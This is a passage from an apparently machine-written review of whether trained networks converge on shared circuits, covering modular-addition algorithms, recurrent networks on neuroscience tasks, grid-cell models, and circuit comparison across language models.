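Even the rule of one frequency per unit can fail if the network is too small. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, showed that a single unit trained alone can end with a mixture of frequencies. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, which requires at least 4(p − 1) units.

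The pattern also appears in larger networks on tasks other than the original one. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each unit has one frequency when a network adds pairs of remainders, one modulo 3 and the other modulo 5. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model that learned modular addition as part of a larger arithmetic task. One of the model's MLP units closely matched the predicted wave of frequency 11.

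### Clock and pizza

Even networks that use circles may use them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. The clock needs to multiply the positions of a and b, which attention can do because it multiplies the information it moves by weights that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with constant attention, which always gives the two numbers equal weight, and found an algorithm they called the "pizza".

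The pizza algorithm averages the two positions. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. The network can work out the answer from this line using absolute values, which are easy to build from standard units. The score becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor weakens the signal when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both have the answer 2. The clock gives that answer a score of 1 for both sums, while the pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 6 + 3.

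Zhong and colleagues compared the two formulas with the outputs of a network with constant attention, isolating one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance, and the clock formula about 75 percent. They also measured how much the right answer's score depended on a − b, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with standard attention. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

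Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, met their criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. A direction that mixes two frequencies would fail this strict criterion, so some of these networks may still have computed with waves. Even so, the networks that failed it are the largest gap in the argument that the task leads to one kind of solution.

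### Whether the two algorithms are really different

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that clock and pizza networks share one geometry. They start from the observation that the input to a first-layer MLP unit is approximately

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ vary from unit to unit. They assume that the two phases follow the same distribution and are not restricted to a few values. Two cases then follow for the units that share a frequency:

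- If φ = ψ in every unit, two numbers are enough to determine the inputs to all the units: the sum of the two cosines and the sum of the two sines. These give the pizza's midpoint, multiplied by two, and together the points for all pairs fill a disc.
- If the phases are independent, four numbers are needed, namely the positions of a and b on their separate circles. The points then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two positions turns the torus into the disc.

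The clock's representation, in which every pair already lies on a circle at its summed angle, can't occur under these conditions.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of trained networks. With both constant and standard attention, units tended to respond most strongly when a was close to b, as they should if φ = ψ. They also downloaded one pizza network and one clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. For the frequency examined in each, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance in the units' inputs, and both networks formed the same disc. Only an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus.

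This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer give their MLP units nearly the same information. The theorem adds less to the argument against the clock, because its starting formula is a function of a plus a function of b, which already excludes products of the two. The evidence against products comes from the measurement, but a component with less than 1 percent of the variance could still affect the output. The shared disc also doesn't explain why the scores of the two example networks in the original study depended so differently on a − b. The networks may differ in how they turn the same geometry into an answer.

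*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a more abstract description that covers clocks, pizzas and MLPs. The algorithm it describes resembles finding a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. In the networks, units of one frequency narrow the answer down to a group of candidates that are close together on that frequency's circle, and combining several frequencies leaves one candidate. The description captures what the networks have in common partly by leaving out how they compute each narrowing step, which is where clock and pizza are supposed to differ.

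### A family of solutions for other groups

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on seven groups and described one algorithm for all of them. The network assigns each element a matrix, chosen so that multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of their combination. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. The network then scores each answer c by how close the product is to the matrix of c. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to a representation by rotations.

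A group has a fixed list of basic representations, and a network can use any selection that distinguishes the answers. Across 50 seeds on the reorderings of five objects, most networks used two of the six non-trivial representations, but the number, the choice and the order of learning varied. The networks also learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another that would have performed better for the same total size of weights. Morwani and colleagues proved that the network with the largest margin on this group uses all six, again under their own measure of size. So these networks learn the kind of feature the proof describes, but most don't learn the full set.

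Chughtai and colleagues took their results as evidence for the weak form of universality and against the strong form. Even the weak form is disputed here, because McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues found a different algorithm, based on subsets of the group, in networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions.

### What the task decides and what chance decides

When p is prime, modular addition has a symmetry that makes every frequency equally good. With p = 7, for example, multiplying every number by 2 and taking remainders turns 5 + 4 = 2 into 3 + 1 = 4, which is also true. Multiplications like this leave the complete set of addition facts unchanged and can turn any frequency into any other. Which frequencies a network learns must therefore depend on something outside the task, such as the random starting weights or the choice of training pairs. The reorderings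 of five objects have no symmetry that makes all their representations equivalent, and networks learned some representations more often than others. The simplest was among the two learned most often, and none of the 50 networks learned the six-dimensional one.

The number of frequencies is less arbitrary. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide network built from waves with random phases gives the right answer for any choice of non-zero frequencies, so correctness alone doesn't require many. Confidence does, because a few frequencies leave close rivals. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with m randomly chosen frequencies of equal weight, the right answer beats every rival by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

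m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For p = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a gap above 0.4 (δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5). For p = 10,007, eight are enough for the same chance of a gap above 0.8. In trained networks with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings used every frequency, as the network with the largest margin does.

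| Feature of the trained network | What mainly determines it |
|---|---|
| The right answer for every pair | The task |
| One frequency per unit | The preference for a large margin, given enough units |
| How many frequencies appear | The architecture and the penalty on weights |
| How strongly the scores depend on a − b | The strength of attention and the width |
| Which frequencies appear, if not all do | The starting weights and the choice of training pairs |

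An explanation of the waves therefore has to include the penalty, but not the random seed. When Nanda and colleagues trained their transformers on part of the data without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks fitted the training pairs but never generalized to the rest.

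## Recurrent networks trained on the tasks of neuroscience

A network that does modular addition answers in one pass. Many laboratory tasks in neuroscience take longer: a monkey sees a target, waits a few seconds and then looks towards where the target was. To model such tasks, researchers use recurrent networks, whose feedback carries information forward in time. The state of the network is the list of its units' activities, and each new state depends on the previous one and the current input:

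h(t) = F(h(t − 1), x(t))

The smallest useful example has a single unit,

h(t) = tanh[2h(t − 1) + 3x(t)],

where the input x is usually 0 but sometimes a pulse of 1 or −1. Without input, a state of 0.957 stays where it is, because tanh(2 × 0.957) = 0.957. Such a state is a fixed point. The states −0.957 and 0 are also fixed points, but 0 is unstable: a state of 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and eventually 0.957. The two stable fixed points are attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them. A pulse of −1 takes the state from 0.957 to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.957, so the unit remembers the sign of the last pulse. Larger networks can have a whole line or ring of neighbouring fixed points, which can store a continuous quantity such as a direction.

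Researchers train a recurrent network on the task an animal performed, then compare the network's activity with recordings from the animal's brain. If the two match even though training used no recordings, the task might explain why.

### Why hard tasks should have similar solutions

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) gives a general argument for expecting such matches. Its main example is layered networks without recurrence, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. After researchers fitted a linear map from the networks' units to neurons, the networks predicted the neurons' responses in several visual areas of the primate brain. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers that corresponded to a different brain area predicted the responses less well.

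Cao and Yamins argue that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can do it, and the more alike any two of those networks are likely to be, which they call the contravariance principle. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Far more networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background than can sort photographs. Cao and Yamins therefore advise researchers to start with a demanding, realistic task, whereas experimenters usually start with the simplest version.

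Cao and Yamins describe the principle as a tautology, which is true of the number of solutions but not of their similarity. For example, among the whole numbers from −10 to 10, twenty have a square of at least 1 and only two have a square of at least 100, but those two, −10 and 10, are the farthest apart. Researchers therefore have to check in each case whether a hard task leaves one kind of solution or several.

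The argument also holds only if the training task resembles what evolution selected the brain to do, the network's architecture is biologically plausible, and the demands of the task shaped the brain's circuit more than accidents of ancestry or development did. Cao and Yamins add that the approach works best when networks are only just large enough for the task.

Network size is central to a mathematical version that Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved for layered networks. Suppose that at two neighbouring layers a linear map, plus a constant, turns the activity of network A into that of network B. Researchers usually regard this as a loose match, because such a map can mix units together. The theorem shows that every unit of A whose nonlinearity matters for the task must then correspond to a single unit of B, apart from scale. For standard units, this is because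 a unit's output has a kink where its input crosses zero, and the map can't remove the kink. The share of units that must match is at least

m/d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of such units with which any network of that design could solve the task. A second set of theorems extends the match from the last layer back to earlier ones.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is "probably inevitable". But if a task needs 30 units, the theorem guarantees a match for 75 percent of a 40-unit layer and only 3 percent of a 1,000-unit layer. Brains and trained networks may both have many more units than a task needs, so the guarantee could be weak in practice.

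### Shared fixed points, different geometry

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested how much the solutions vary. They combined four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of weight penalty into 96 configurations. They trained each configuration with 30 seeds on each of three tasks, which gave 2,880 networks per task.

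In one task, a network received three streams of pulses and had to report the sign of the last pulse in each. Three copies of the one-unit memory described above could do this. Together they would have 3³ = 27 fixed points, eight of them stable, one for each combination of signs. The trained networks also had eight stable fixed points, at the corners of a rough cube, and partly unstable ones that steered the state from corner to corner. To compare networks, the researchers started each one 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The maps of these transitions were very similar across architectures.

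The geometry of activity varied much more. When networks were compared by how well a linear map could align their activity, they grouped by architecture and activation function. On another task, some untrained networks resembled trained ones more than trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other. A high similarity score between a model and a brain may therefore reflect the model's architecture more than a shared solution, so comparisons with untrained networks are essential.

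The shared arrangement also has exceptions. When networks had to add up one of two noisy inputs, they all formed an approximate line attractor, but its structure differed somewhat with the activation function. The simplest architecture stored the running total along a single direction of activity, while the others spread it over many. The comparison also required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so in the three-stream task Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded networks with an unusual number, fewer than 10 percent of the total.

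The demands of the three-stream task largely explain the eight stable states, because a network that must hold any of eight memories for an unpredictable time needs a lasting state for each. This task-demand explanation is good, but it covers little beyond the number of states and the routes between them.

### Dynamical motifs

Brains perform many tasks with the same neurons. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained each network on 15 tasks. In most of these, the network received a direction as input and had to respond in the same direction ("pro") or the opposite one ("anti"), either immediately or after a delay. Others involved categories or comparisons. A separate input signalled the current task.

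A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern of activity that carries out a particular computation, such as an attractor, a decision boundary or a rotation. It is closer to a canonical computation than to the wiring motifs that other researchers build into recurrent networks, because the network applies the same operation in different tasks. To test whether two tasks shared a motif, Driscoll and colleagues changed the task signal from one task's to the other's in steps of 5 percent and tracked the fixed points. Tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring attractor, which moved smoothly as the signal changed. When it was time to respond, the ring rotated into a position where it could drive the output. For a delayed anti task and an immediate pro task, the relevant fixed point jumped instead, so these tasks probably shared no motif at that stage, though a different path between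 the two signals might still have connected their fixed points.

Tasks grouped similarly across 48 settings of network size, activation function and other choices. Much larger networks trained without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing.

To test what the motifs do, the researchers grouped units by the task stages in which their activity varied most, then silenced one group at a time. Silencing the group for delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response, because the ring no longer rotated into place. Silencing the group for anti stimuli left the fixed points of a pro task almost unchanged. These groups were visible only in networks whose units couldn't have negative activity. Networks with tanh units had similar motifs, but different motifs were spread across the same units.

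Motifs also made new tasks easier to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on other tasks, froze all the weights, and then trained only the input that signalled a new task. The new task was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one (an "anti" response). Prior training on just two tasks, one with an anti response and one with a memory, worked about as well as training on all 14 others. When the prior training included no anti task, learning was much slower.

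This is strong evidence that the motifs have functions, but it doesn't show that sharing them is the best design. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that networks share motifs because the tasks share parts, and that gradient descent may also contribute. Tasks with unusual requirements had motifs of their own, which supports the first explanation. The experimenters chose tasks with overlapping parts, so the amount of sharing partly reflects that choice.

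### Several optimal circuits for one memory

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A linear network receives a number as a brief pulse and must output it after a fixed delay τ. Its activity x follows

dx/dt = −x + Wx + bu(t),

where u is the input and W and b are the recurrent and input weights. Infinitely many networks can do this, so Qian and Pehlevan asked which one is best under different costs.

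If large weights are penalized, the best weight matrix W has rank 1, so it acts along only one direction of activity. Activity in this direction feeds back on itself with strength α and therefore decays at a rate of only 1 − α. With α = 0.99, 90 percent of the signal remains after a delay of 10 time units, compared with less than 0.005 percent without feedback. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a similar solution.

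If activity must be kept low, a long chain of units works better than holding the number throughout the delay. A weak signal grows as it passes from unit to unit and reaches full size only when the network has to produce its output. The total activity can be as low as about πτ/N for N units, so a larger network can store the number with less activity, but it needs many large weights.

Pressure for robustness to noise works against this near-silent design. Let q(t) measure how much a small disturbance to each unit at time t changes the final output. For an input of 1, the final output is x(t) · q(t) at every moment of the delay, so this product must always equal 1. If activity is a tenth as large, sensitivity must be at least ten times as large, and noise has a correspondingly greater effect. Over the whole delay, this gives

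E_x E_q ≥ τ²,

where E_x is the total squared activity and E_q the total squared sensitivity. For a delay of 10, a network with E_x = 5 must have an E_q of at least 20.

| What is costly | What the best network does |
|---|---|
| Large weights | Holds the number in one self-sustaining direction |
| Activity | Passes a growing signal along a chain and is almost silent until the end |
| Activity and sensitivity to noise | Uses many directions and keeps activity roughly constant during the delay |

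The same conflict appeared in nonlinear networks. Those under strong pressure for small weights stored one of two stimuli in stable fixed points. When activity was penalised heavily enough relative to weights, the stable fixed points disappeared and the networks relied on precisely timed transient activity. The optimal circuit for this memory therefore depends on the relative penalties on weights and activity. Standard training already favours small weights, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a weight penalty in every configuration. The fixed points their networks shared may partly reflect this preference, although transient activity with fixed timing would work poorly when pulses arrive unpredictably.

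Qian and Pehlevan also trained networks to reproduce one signal recorded from the motor cortex of mice during a delayed choice. Networks with an intermediate penalty on activity best predicted the part of the signal left out of training. As in the mice, small components of the networks' activity strongly influenced the choice. The networks had to be trained with noise to keep the memory stable when the cue to respond came late.

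### Grid cells

Animals can track their position by adding up their own movements, a process called path integration. It lets a rat return home in a roughly straight line without landmarks. Grid cells, in the brain's medial entorhinal cortex, probably contribute to this. Each one fires when the animal is at any corner of a triangular grid that covers the floor. The cells form modules, and within a module the grids have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008), by Yoram Burak and Ila Fiete, showed that a hand-built attractor network can track position with such cells. Researchers disagree about whether training a network to track position is enough to produce grid cells.

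Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) reported that recurrent networks trained on path integration develop hexagonal grid cells if their units cannot have negative activity. The networks were trained to output the activity of simulated place cells rather than coordinates. Each place cell responded most strongly at one location, and its activity profile was a narrow bump minus a wider one (a centre-surround profile), so activity fell below zero in a ring around that location.

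This profile matters because any pattern across a room is a sum of waves of different lengths. For a simple bump of width σ, the strength of waves with frequency k is proportional to e^(−σ²k²/2), which is greatest at k = 0, so no particular spacing stands out. Subtracting a bump that is twice as wide and has the same volume gives

e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−2σ²k²),

which is zero at k = 0 and greatest at about k = 0.96/σ. The target therefore favours waves about 6.5σ long. Units that reproduce it efficiently use waves of this length, and the ban on negative activity makes them combine into hexagons. Whoever chooses σ also chooses the spacing of the grid.

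In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued that researchers had built grid cells into the networks through their choice of training targets. When they trained networks with many different design choices, the networks almost always learned to path integrate but almost never developed grid cells unless the output targets had been chosen and tuned to produce them. They also argued that the targets might be biologically implausible and that the grid-like units lacked key properties of real grid cells.

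Sorscher and colleagues answered with a theory of when grids should appear, in which non-negative activity and centre-surround outputs are essential. They also reported that trained networks fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues replied that the mechanisms producing the grids are unrelated to path integration. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), they concluded that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin.

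The theory explains the failures, but it also implies that the task alone isn't enough. In their review of the dispute, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) consider the need for tuning a minor problem, because the brain could use the right settings. They consider the targets a more serious problem, because ordinary bumps fit real place cells better than centre-surround profiles do.

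Later work separated the effects of the target from those of the task. Centre-surround targets produce hexagonal cells even without path integration, but the grids then fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. When the network must also path integrate, the grids share one orientation, as they do in a real module. This is because, when all the grids are shifted copies of one another, the active cell and the movement determine which cell should be active next, wherever the animal is.

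Dorrell and Whittington also compared the best codes under linear and nonlinear objectives when neurons are scarce. Neither objective includes centre-surround cells. The linear objective keeps rewarding the network for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart, while the nonlinear one stops once they are distinct enough.

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
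|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells that fire in several scattered places | Several modules of grid cells |

Rats have several modules, which matches the last cell of the table. But when there were more neurons than positions, place cells were best in all four cases. The review is partly a defence of Dorrell and Whittington's own theory, but Schaeffer and colleagues later obtained several aligned modules by training networks with the same kind of nonlinear objective and other constraints. Both sides can therefore produce grid cells without centre-surround targets, though not from path integration alone.

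### What the task contributes and what the modeller adds

Removing a task while keeping everything else the same tests whether the task explains a feature. In the centre-surround models, hexagons still form without path integration, so path integration doesn't explain them there. Alignment disappears without path integration under several different coding objectives, so alignment is the better candidate for an explanation based on task demands.

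They should also keep the task and vary the other choices, as Schaeffer and colleagues did. If the feature disappears, the choices it depends on are part of the explanation, and the task may be too. Those choices need support from evidence other than the match they produce. Non-negative activity has such support, because a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes, but centre-surround place cells don't. Architecture is also a choice. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) describes a sequence-memory task on which ordinary recurrent networks learn separate memory slots, while networks with an external memory learn a path integrator.

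If a task explains why a network develops a feature, that feature should help the network do the task. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2022), in *Coherently Remapping Toroidal Cells But Not Grid Cells*, found that trained networks of the Sorscher type could track position without their grid cells because other cells performed path integration. In mice, however, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells impaired path integration. A network can therefore have grid cells like the brain's and still do the task differently.

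The mechanism for updating position is a harder test, because no trained network has yet reproduced it. Some real grid cells also respond to the direction of movement, and their connections seem to shift which grid cells are active as the animal moves. If networks developed this mechanism when trained to path integrate under independently justified constraints, and lost it when they no longer had to path integrate, that would be much stronger evidence for the role of the task than a match in the shape of the grid.

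## How far circuits repeat across inputs and language models

Researchers can train a small recurrent network hundreds of times and count how often each solution appears. They can rarely do this with a language model, so the evidence that circuits recur comes from comparing circuits across a few models, or across different inputs to the same model.

### The evidence behind the universality hypothesis

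Olah and colleagues presented universality in 2020 as one of three claims they called speculative. They had much better evidence that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors than that other models share its circuits. Images generated to excite these units contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. The units respond to artificial curves near their preferred orientation, but not to straight lines or sharp corners. As a curve rotates, one unit gradually stops responding and the unit for the next orientation starts. The wiring provides further evidence: the incoming weights implement a method for detecting curves, later units use the result to detect circles and spirals, and weights set by hand according to this method largely reproduce the units' behaviour. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues reconstructed the whole algorithm as an artificial network.

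Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in other image models, and units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. This is evidence that some simple features recur. They wrote that a proper test of universality would show that the same features form in many models, and then that the same weights connect them. Correlated activity isn't enough to show that two features are the same, because a detector of fur would correlate with a detector of dogs. They had not done this test, so the universality of circuits remained a conjecture.

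Their list of motifs was also informal. Besides "unioning over cases", it includes equivariance, where the weights between curve detectors rotate with the orientation the units detect, and superposition, where the network has a unit for cars in one layer and spreads that feature over several dog detectors in the next. Each description fits many different wirings, so a motif is easier to find again than the same circuit.

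### How to find a circuit and compare it with another

Most methods for finding circuits in language models rely on activation patching. For example, to study how a model continues "A B C D … A B C" with D, researchers run it on this clean prompt and on a corrupted one, in which random tokens replace the second "A B C". They then repeat one of the runs, replacing a single component's activity with its activity from the other run. The component is necessary if its corrupted activity removes the right answer from the clean run, and sufficient if its clean activity restores that answer in the corrupted run.

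An automated method called ACDC applies this to every edge. It deletes an edge if replacing the signal it carries changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. Faster methods estimate the effect of each replacement from the slope of the output. Researchers then check how well the remaining circuit works on its own, for example with the faithfulness score

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty),

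where m is how far the right answer's logit exceeds that of a chosen wrong answer. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 when every edge carries corrupted activity and 3 for the circuit, then f is 4/5.

There are three common ways to compare two circuits:

- **Overlap** is the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.
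- **Transfer** is how well a circuit found on one set of inputs works on another set.
- **Specificity** is how much more a task suffers when researchers remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's circuit.

Overlap between circuits can mislead when a model has more than one route to an answer. Suppose either of two routes is enough on its own. Deleting one doesn't change the output, so ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. Two runs that test the routes in opposite orders would return circuits with no overlap, even though the model is the same.

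### Components recur, but mostly because every task needs them

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested six tasks on five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of the model's parts with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples. The researchers did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with individual neurons inside the MLPs.

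| Measure | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

At the level of heads and MLPs, circuits recur across inputs but are hardly specific to their task. In one model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Removing a whole MLP disrupts many computations, so a high rate of reuse doesn't show that the model has a mechanism for the task. Addition was an exception. Removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's reduced accuracy on addition by 95 percent, compared with 25 percent on the other tasks.

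The result for neurons is the opposite. Few of them recur, but removing the ones that do (roughly a thousand per task) usually harms performance on that task far more than on others. A task can therefore have a recurring core even when few of its neurons are reused.

The circuit found also depends on the method. Two ways of estimating importance gave circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23. With one of these methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Differences between circuits from two studies can therefore come more from the methods than from the models.

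### Different circuits for the same copying task

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the method and the task fixed and changed only the words in the prompts. The task was to copy a token from an earlier occurrence of a sequence, which induction heads can do. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training text and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, which gave 75 circuits.

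In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Repeated runs on the same band overlapped by only 0.39, so most of the variation comes from the search rather than from differences in how the model handles rare and common words. Two random sets that each contain a share p of the edges have an expected overlap of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.014 for circuits of this size, so an overlap of 0.37 is far above chance.

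Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. The edges shared by all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71 percent of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding edges found in only one band's circuit raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 percent as much as on that band, so these edges help with copying in general. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap between the edges shared by all five and the full circuits.

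A negative result like this is informative only if the test could have found a difference, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the network had to copy from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorized table. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention and that table lookup relied on MLPs. In these networks, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

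They also swapped the model's internal state at the last position between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped state at least 94 percent of the time. This result adds less than it seems to because the swap worked best in late layers, where the state probably already contains the answer, however the model found it.

Whole circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits from common words reached 72 percent accuracy on rare words, while circuits from rare words reached 92 percent on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of edges in the circuits from rare words. In a smaller replication on choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, band-specific edges again transferred well, but the circuits from rare words were not consistently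 larger.

### When circuits do not transfer

Changing only the words of a task is a mild test of whether its circuit repeats. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter of a task while keeping the rule for the right answer. In three language models, they found a circuit for each version and tested each circuit on the other versions.

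| Task | Pairs of versions | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Working out who receives an object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |

Copying again passed every time, so it seems to be a favourable case. The box task dominates the totals because it makes up three quarters of the pairs. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

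A circuit can transfer between tasks because it captures a shared mechanism or because it is large enough to contain several. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition and box problems. Circuits found on only one of these tasks nearly or completely failed on the other, with faithfulness scores of −0.17 and 0.12. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Almost all of its edges belonged to one or both of the separate circuits, so it probably contained two mechanisms.

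### What two models share

Edges in one model have no obvious counterparts in another, so comparing models requires another shared unit. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, used concepts from the grammar of programming languages, such as loops and import statements. The study covers 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust in two independently trained code models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder.

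For each concept, some prompts used the construct and others contained its keyword in another role, such as in a comment. The concept fraction is the share of the neurons active for the construct that are inactive for the keyword in other roles. If 100 neurons respond to import statements and 70 of them also respond to the word "import" in a comment, the fraction is 0.3.

The concepts ranked similarly in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For some Python keywords, the number of active neurons jumped in Qwen's second and third layers, while in DeepSeek it stayed near zero until about layer 10 and then rose gradually. Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get circuitry, and the model determines where that circuitry is and how it develops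 across layers.

The agreement on concepts may partly reflect the keywords. Wilam finds that the fraction depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, which is a property of the language that both models would learn. The disagreement about layers could also come from the cutoff for counting a neuron as active. The cutoff was an activity of 0.5 in both models, which could be strict in one and lenient in the other. Wilam tested the circuits by ablation only for Python in Qwen. Of the seven concepts with reported results, four passed clearly, two passed marginally, and one failed.

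Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare models without first describing their algorithms. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. If two models share an algorithm, a model's internal activity should be no closer to its own variant's than to the other model's. The score is 1 if the two comparisons are indistinguishable and 0 if the variant is always closer. On the task of working out who receives an object, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.73 on average within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families. But the models also differ in design and training, and among recurrent networks such differences strongly affected the geometry of activity even when the fixed points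 matched.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic are 52 to 82 percent similar in structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and cautions against calling them universal on this evidence.

### Multiple realization or an incomplete search

Differences in parts do not by themselves refute recurrence. They can have at least three sources, and only one of them is multiple realization.

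The search may be unstable and return different edges for the same model and inputs. Or several small circuits may each be enough to reproduce the behaviour, with no basis for choosing one as the model's own. Makou and colleagues have direct evidence for both. They do not claim to have shown that the model contains several independent pathways. Showing that would require removing alternative circuits one at a time and together. Their 75 circuits are therefore better evidence about the limits of circuit discovery than about multiple realization.

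The difference between GPT-2 and Pythia is a better candidate for multiple realization, because the models do the same task and the evidence for a difference comes from more than one method. The ability to do the task recurs in both models, but whether anything more specific recurs depends on how one describes the circuits.

### Choosing a level of description

The same function can be computed in different ways. One version of the network that outputs the gap between two numbers has two working units, and another has four, each with half the output weight. A lookup table could also give the same answers.

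| Description | What it fits | Prediction for the inputs 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It outputs the gap | Both networks and the table | None about removing a part |
| One group of units computes x − y and another y − x | Both networks | Silencing the first group gives 0 |
| One unit computes x − y and another y − x | The two-unit network | Silencing the first unit gives 0 |

In the four-unit network, silencing one unit gives 1.5, so the last description is false for that network. The first is true of all three systems because it omits how they work. The middle description is the most useful for comparing the networks, since it is true of both and still predicts what an intervention will do. The dispute over whether clock and pizza networks share an algorithm is partly a similar choice between levels of description.

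Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the general requirement precise. A network implements an algorithm if there is a translation T from the network's states to the algorithm's variables such that

T(network after intervention i) = algorithm after the corresponding intervention,

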